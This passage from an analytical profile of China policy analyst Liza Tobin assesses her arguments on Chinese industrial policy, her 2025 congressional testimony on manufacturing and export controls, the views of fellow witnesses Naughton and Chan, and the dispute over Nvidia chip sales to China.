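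Tobin most wanted to protect biotechnology. The Chinese company BGI bought the Californian firm Complete Genomics in 2013, despite security concerns, and later became the world's largest genetic research organisation. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued in the same journal that people who worry about China obtaining American biomedical data often forget how hard such data are to use. Tobin replied in a footnote that Beijing's stated intentions and its record in other industries were worrying whether or not it could use the data. This is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't answer their point, because restricting access to the data achieves little if the data are of little use.

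### How much the cases prove

Nearly all the industries Tobin described in detail ended in Chinese success, so her examples show that the pattern exists but not how often Beijing tries it and fails. She conceded that China's industrial policies had led to waste and that ambitious targets don't guarantee results. Computer chips fit the pattern less well. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put Chinese support for the industry at about $142 billion between 2014 and 2023, compared with $39 billion in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *China spending 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*. Tobin acknowledged that the complexity of chipmaking had still held China back in some areas, so money and theft evidently work better in some industries than in others.

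The cases also can't show how much of each success was due to the state. Tobin accepted that ordinary economic causes had played a part. The economist Yao Yang similarly wrote in Project Syndicate in October 2019 that government had an obvious role in China's growth but did not deserve credit for all of it. Tobin did cite one study that went beyond selected examples. When a Chinese five-year plan targeted and subsidised a sector, the same sector in the United States tended to have fewer new firms and lower output, employment and earnings. This is better evidence than another case study, but it is still a correlation, and Chinese planners may have picked industries in which American firms were already weakening.

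Another objection is that these policies are not new. An anonymous reviewer told Tobin that China's policies were a variant of neomercantilism, in which a state uses protection and other economic intervention to build its wealth and power, made more potent by China's size and the state's control over companies. She quoted the comment in a footnote and agreed that there were historical precedents. By 2025 Tobin was saying that brute force economics shared features with "garden-variety mercantilism" but differed in its force, scale and ruthlessness. Two of those three are differences of degree. The term is a useful reminder that subsidy, coercion and theft can serve the same firm, but it is less useful for working out which of them caused the damage.

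Economists also disagree about who pays for China's approach. Brookings' *The Chinese Growth Experience* recounts that Justin Lin described that approach in 2008 as a "Comparative Advantage Defying" strategy that brought many benefits but created its own problems. This supports Tobin's view that China was not following comparative advantage, but it also points to the cost to China itself. In Noahpinion's *Bad and good arguments for industrial policy*, the economist Noah Smith rejected the claim that production subsidies make consumers better off by creating abundance. He thought most of China's very high investment came at the expense of ordinary Chinese people's consumption. But he accepted that subsidies can correct some harms that markets ignore, for a fairly narrow range of goods. Solar panels are a plausible candidate, because they replace fuels whose pollution harms people other than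 the buyer.

Tobin accepted that economic laws would probably make such an expensive policy fail eventually, but she argued that nobody could predict when and that foreign industries might not survive until then. Events so far have supported her view. In its *U.S. China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that China had become more dependent on export manufacturing despite more than ten years of promises to rebalance towards consumption.

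### The $248 billion estimate

Tobin's main evidence for the scale of Chinese support was an estimate that Beijing spends $248 billion on industrial policy "in a single year". In her 2025 testimony, she gave the year as 2022 and cited her own article. The figure is actually for 2019 and comes from *Red Ink*, a CSIS study by DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy (2022), which used that year to avoid pandemic distortions. Tobin may have mistaken the year of publication for the year of the spending.

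The mistake matters most for her claim to the commission that China's spending in 2022 "dwarfed" American and European efforts. DiPippo and colleagues found that China spent more than twice as much as the United States in 2019, before Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act with its $52 billion for semiconductors. They examined only two European countries, France and Germany.

The number is probably too low, because DiPippo and colleagues left out anything they couldn't quantify. They added up direct subsidies, tax breaks, below-market credit and state investment funds, and arrived at a minimum of 1.73 per cent of China's GDP. That was more than double the share in South Korea, the next-largest spender relative to its economy. Kennedy later changed some of the assumptions and reached 4.9 per cent, or about $700 billion a year, according to The Wire China's *Big Spender* (2022). The estimates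 are good evidence that China spends a great deal, but the exact amount is uncertain because the second is nearly triple the first. The study also didn't assess whether the spending worked, so it can't show how much of China's success in solar panels or ships came from state support.

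## Testimony and commentary on technology and AI since 2021

After moving to SCSP, a nonprofit, in November 2021, Tobin could argue publicly for one policy and leave the objections to others. At the NSC she had needed to find wording that many departments would accept. She also no longer took part in government decisions, since SCSP can only try to persuade officials and members of Congress. Her article on brute force economics dates from her second year as SCSP's senior director for economy.

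### Her own writing and her colleagues' reports

SCSP's reports often list several authors or none, so it is easy to credit Tobin with too much. She later took several figures for her testimony from SCSP's 2024 *National Action Plan for United States Leadership in Advanced Manufacturing*, which her footnotes credit to Brady Helwig, Addis Goldman and others. She may be one of the others, and as head of the economy work she probably had some say in the plan, but Helwig's name comes first. Helwig also wrote SCSP's 2023 plan for chips and computing. Tobin took one of her main trade proposals from a 2025 memo on the economy for Trump's transition team. The memo lists only SCSP as its author, but given her job, Tobin likely worked on it.

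Tobin is listed first, ahead of Goldman and Katie Kurata, on "Beyond Fusion: Preparing for Systems Rivalry", an August 2024 article for the defence website War on the Rocks. The article starts with military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of removing the boundary between civilian and military technology. Tobin later cited it for the claims that this policy has grown into a plan to harness all of the state's and society's resources for national power, and that the party sees its COVID-19 response as a successful test of such mobilisation. The party's praise for that response is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a war, which would make very different demands on factories.

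In July 2023 she submitted written testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which examines competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's *Witness Testimony* (2023) lists hers among seven additional written statements, separate from the three main witnesses. She later described the statement as a further discussion of Chinese industrial plans, including Made in China 2025 and the science plan of 2006. A written statement involves no questioning, so her appearance before the USCC in February 2025 was a better test of her ideas.

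### Manufacturing as China's main advantage

The USCC called that hearing to ask who was winning, ten years after Beijing launched Made in China 2025. Tobin, by then at Garnaut Global, testified that manufacturing was China's key strategic advantage and that Washington still underrated it. China's share of the world's gross manufacturing output rose from about 9 per cent in 2001 to 35 per cent in 2020, when the American share was 12 per cent, Japan's 6 per cent and Germany's 4 per cent.

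These figures, from the economist Richard Baldwin, count everything that factories sell, including the parts they bought from other factories. A sheet of steel counts once when it leaves the mill and again inside a car. This raises the total for a country that makes its own parts and materials, so the figures exaggerate how much value Chinese factories add. This matters less for Tobin's purpose, because she was worried about China's ability to carry out every stage of production at home.

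She also argued that factories lead to inventions. Engineers who work beside a production line find better ways to make things, and they learn which new designs a factory can produce in quantity. Tobin told the commission that China had innovated in this way, disproving an old belief in Washington that it could only borrow and steal technology.

Her main example was robots. A Chinese plan for 2016 to 2020 set a target of 150,000 industrial robots a year, and production reached 237,000 in 2020 and 363,000 in 2021. By 2023 China was installing more industrial robots than all other countries combined, a figure she took from Robert Atkinson of ITIF. That is a high share even for a country with about a third of world output. But Chinese firms supplied only a little over half of domestic demand in early 2024, so the country still bought many of its robots abroad.

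Tobin contrasted this with the United States, where she said only 12 per cent of factories use advanced robotics. She gave no matching figure for China, so the comparison is inexact. Most American manufacturers are small or medium-sized, and in her view they often lack the money and expertise to modernise. She thought American companies were inventing plenty of good equipment and that the difficulty was getting it into ordinary factories.

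Tobin asked the commissioners to remember one idea above all, "industrial AI", by which she meant the use in factories of the kind of AI that already writes text. Her example was a person with no coding experience who designs a drone component on a tablet and gets it into production within days. If that becomes normal, a country with good software but few factories will gain much less from AI than one that also has many factories. Tobin saw a limited period in which the United States could catch up, because factories were changing anyway and many companies wanted to move some production out of China.

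Her second worry was a long war, because American arms makers depend on China for critical supplies, including rare earths and some materials in explosives. Commissioner Hal Brands asked how the strategy would differ if a conflict were three to five years away instead of fifteen. Tobin replied that the technology was ready and that government procurement was the obstacle. This doesn't really answer Brands, since a plan to train workers and re-equip thousands of small factories would take much of those three to five years.

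### Promote, pushback and pooling

Tobin grouped her proposals under "promote", "pushback" and "pooling", which closely match the three parts of the selective disentanglement she had proposed in 2022. The "promote" proposals focused much more on manufacturing than in 2022. She wanted the government to finish carrying out the CHIPS Act, help small manufacturers buy digital equipment, and train or admit more skilled workers.

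Vice Chair Randall Schriver pointed out that politicians promise to bring back manufacturing to create jobs, while robots reduce the number of jobs. Tobin replied that American factories already had 600,000 vacancies and needed automation because they could not find enough people. She later added that the jobs had already been lost to China years earlier. The vacancies are good evidence against the claim that there is no work, but they are less reassuring for a machine operator whose job disappears and who lacks the software skills for the new one.

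Under "pushback", Tobin proposed tighter export controls and a "presumption of subsidy". The government would assume that any Chinese company in a strategic sector receives state support, and the company would face higher trade barriers unless it proved otherwise. She modelled the idea on the American law that bars goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove that they were made without forced labour.

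Commissioner Carte Goodwin asked which sectors the presumption would cover, what standard of proof would apply and who would decide. Tobin said she had not worked out all the details. She suggested taking the sectors from one of Beijing's lists, and she expected few Chinese companies to meet the standard. If she is right, the presumption would work much like a permanent tariff on those sectors, and it would be simpler to debate it as one.

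"Pooling" meant a two-track trading system in which democracies with market economies would give each other preferential treatment and trade with China under strict controls. Tobin took the idea from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor. These democracies account for more than 60 per cent of the world economy, so together they would have more weight than China's market. The plan depends on competing countries agreeing on whom to trust, and on Washington treating them as partners even when it has complaints about their trade.

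### Where Naughton and Chan differed

Barry Naughton, who studies the Chinese economy at the University of California San Diego, and Kyle Chan, then a researcher at Princeton, testified on the same panel. Both agreed with Tobin that China's industrial effort was a serious challenge to the United States. They disagreed with her mainly about how much trade and investment to give up, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025).

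Naughton wanted a limited decoupling. He thought the United States should protect perhaps 20 technical fields for its security and keep buying cheap Chinese goods in hundreds of others, because cheap supplies make American companies more competitive. He argued that trying to make everything at home would repeat Beijing's mistake, since the pursuit of self-sufficiency was doing China serious harm through waste and an unresolved housing crisis. Tobin agreed that the Chinese economy was slowing but warned that it was so large that China could still direct huge sums to chosen industries.

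He also gave the Chinese state less credit. In his account, DeepSeek came from a private investment company, and electric cars grew out of a dense network of local battery and component makers. The government had helped by educating engineers and keeping its support steady. China had done less well in chips, because a modern chip factory needs many kinds of equipment and expertise at once and small firms cannot enter the business by trial and error. If he is right, Tobin's examples of state success are partly examples of fierce competition among private firms, and American subsidies alone would not reproduce that success.

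Tobin and Naughton differed most clearly on solar power. Tobin saw the industry as a warning about Chinese dumping. Naughton wanted Chinese companies to build solar panel and battery factories in the United States, because the panels involve no secrets and Americans could learn from the Chinese engineers. Beijing can cut off shipments from China more easily than it can cut off a factory in the United States, but the factory may still need Chinese machinery. Chan noted that China now makes the equipment used to produce solar panels.

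Chan's view of the danger was closer to Tobin's. He said the United States had to compete intensively in a growing number of industries or let China dominate them, and he wanted to stop American companies from handing over even outdated technology. But he also proposed copying China's method of trading market access for know-how, especially in batteries and electric cars. Schriver asked whether the Chinese were too smart to fall for their own trick. Chan conceded that Chinese authorities were already discouraging companies from sharing their core technology, but he still saw some room for deals.

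Commissioner Cliff Sims asked Tobin, a former CIA analyst, whether the United States should now steal Chinese technology, given that China had stolen American technology for years. Tobin said the president and Congress would have to decide, and she doubted that American intelligence agencies still had the access in China to do it. Naughton suggested rebuilding the government's ability to monitor Chinese technology from public sources as a simpler first step. Tobin had done this kind of work at Defense Group.

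### Export controls and DeepSeek

At the end of the session, all three witnesses described export controls as essential or critical. Tobin had written that they were "a speed bump, not a moat", meaning that they would delay China in making advanced AI chips but not stop it permanently. Controls are therefore worthwhile if the United States uses the extra time to build up its own industry, and much less so if it doesn't.

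DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to the best American ones, which raised the question of whether the controls were working. Tobin thought the model strengthened the case for them. She said DeepSeek had used American chips, some smuggled, some bought before the controls applied, and some, such as Nvidia's H20, still legal to buy. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese company could do without American chips. It shows that the controls had large gaps, and that good engineers can get more out of limited hardware than many people expected.

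She quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. This is useful evidence because Liang was in a position to know, but he gave the interview in 2024, before the new model, so the chip shortage had not stopped him. Tobin also cited two articles by Dario Amodei, one written with Pottinger. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, so he has a commercial interest in the controls as well as an informed opinion about them.

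She told the commission that America's advantage in chips mattered most in training, and that DeepSeek's advances were more in "inference", which she mistakenly equated with post-training. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions. Post-training is a later stage of training, when a company improves a model's behaviour or reasoning before releasing it. The two suit different chips. The H20 is weak at the heavy calculation that training requires, but its fast memory makes it good at inference. So if DeepSeek's strength did lie in inference, the H20, which Washington still allowed it to buy, was especially helpful.

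Tobin expected the controls to have more effect as AI needed more computing power, provided the government enforced them. On an earlier panel, her former SCSP colleague David Lin had called export controls "a depreciating asset". Both views can be right for a while, because each new generation of American chips widens the gap with China while smugglers and Chinese chipmakers work to close it.

Most of her proposals therefore concerned enforcement. She wanted the rules to cover China as a whole, because companies can easily evade a blacklist. She also suggested a whistleblower programme and AI agents that would search trade data for suspicious shipments and pass them to human investigators. She treated AI as a source of economic and military power, and did not discuss AI safety or the risk of people losing control of AI systems in her statement or her answers at the hearing.

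### Commentary from Garnaut Global

Tobin's best-known articles since leaving SCSP are two that she wrote with Pottinger for The Free Press. The first, *China and America Aren’t Just in a Trade War* (Pottinger and Tobin, 2025), appeared on 10 April 2025, a day after Trump suspended his new "reciprocal" tariffs on dozens of countries for 90 days and raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 125 per cent. Pottinger and Tobin presented the dispute as a fight for the 21st century, and the subtitle called it a "zero-sum contest for global supremacy". In February Tobin had used "zero-sum" for Beijing's approach to trade, which she said spoiled exchanges that could benefit both sides. The subtitle, which an editor may have written, goes further by describing the whole relationship as a contest that only one side can win.

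Singling out China fitted her two-track system better than tariffs on every country did, but the tariff increase was too large and sudden to fit the gradual, selective separation she had recommended in 2022.

CNAS puts "By Liza Tobin" under every item on her list of publications, including some she probably did not write. One is titled "U.S.-China Trade Talks Return to ‘Fragile Ceasefire’ – Former China Director". Tobin is the former China director, so this is most likely an interview with her. Another item, about a Wi-Fi company's factory in Vietnam, sounds like a news report that quotes her. The safest item to attribute to her is "How America Can Stop Getting Played by China", because the page also names a co-author, her former SCSP colleague Goldman.

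### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

The H20 was still legal to sell in China when Tobin testified. The Trump administration blocked sales in the spring of 2025, then reversed the decision. In August, she and Pottinger attacked the reversal in *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025), published in The Free Press. They wrote that Trump's advisers, among whom they counted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded him to lift the ban on a chip that China desperately needed. They warned that unless he restored the ban, people might remember the decision as the moment America surrendered its technological advantage.

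Nvidia reportedly got its licence in return for giving the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. Tobin told The New York Times that Trump was selling national security "for corporate profits", according to Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*. In 2018 she had similarly objected that Americans judged deals with Chinese firms by their quarterly earnings. The payment does not reduce the security risk, and it gives the government a financial interest in larger sales.

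Transformer also cited an Economist report that a shortage of inference chips was limiting the growth of Chinese AI. If so, the H20 was valuable to China even though it was far from Nvidia's best product.

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also depend on its software, and that a ban pushes them towards Huawei. Huawei then gets the revenue and practice it needs to improve, while Nvidia has less to spend on research. Naughton's testimony partly supports this argument. He said that the first trade war had frightened Chinese leaders into reducing their vulnerabilities, and that the more precise controls of 2023 had increased their urgency.

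But he also said that Beijing replaces foreign technology when it can and tries to keep its access to the rest. By that reasoning, China would drop Nvidia as soon as Huawei's chips were good enough, whatever the United States sold it in the meantime. Sales might slow the switch but would probably not prevent it.

CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, a response to the original H20 ban, raised a different objection. It accepted that blocking the chip might buy time but said this was not a strategy, and called instead for more effort to keep foreign talent and build research facilities. Tobin would accept much of this, since her speed bump also only buys time. They disagree about priorities. Tobin considered the restrictions essential, while CSIS worried that they were drawing attention away from renewal at home.

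The US government moved further from Tobin's position in January 2026, when a new rule opened the way for sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip considerably more powerful than the H20. Pottinger (2026) told a House committee that Trump wanted to win the AI competition but might not realise how much this decision would damage his chances. Tobin was not part of that testimony, but the case she and Pottinger had made against the H20 applies more strongly to a better chip. In June 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute was still urging a Senate committee to see export controls as a way to preserve America's advantages.

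Pottinger and Tobin's gravest warning of August 2025 was that people "may" come to remember the decision to allow chip sales to China as a surrender. This is hard to test because they wrote only that it may happen, and because permission to sell chips does not guarantee their delivery. A fair test would need the number of chips that reach China.
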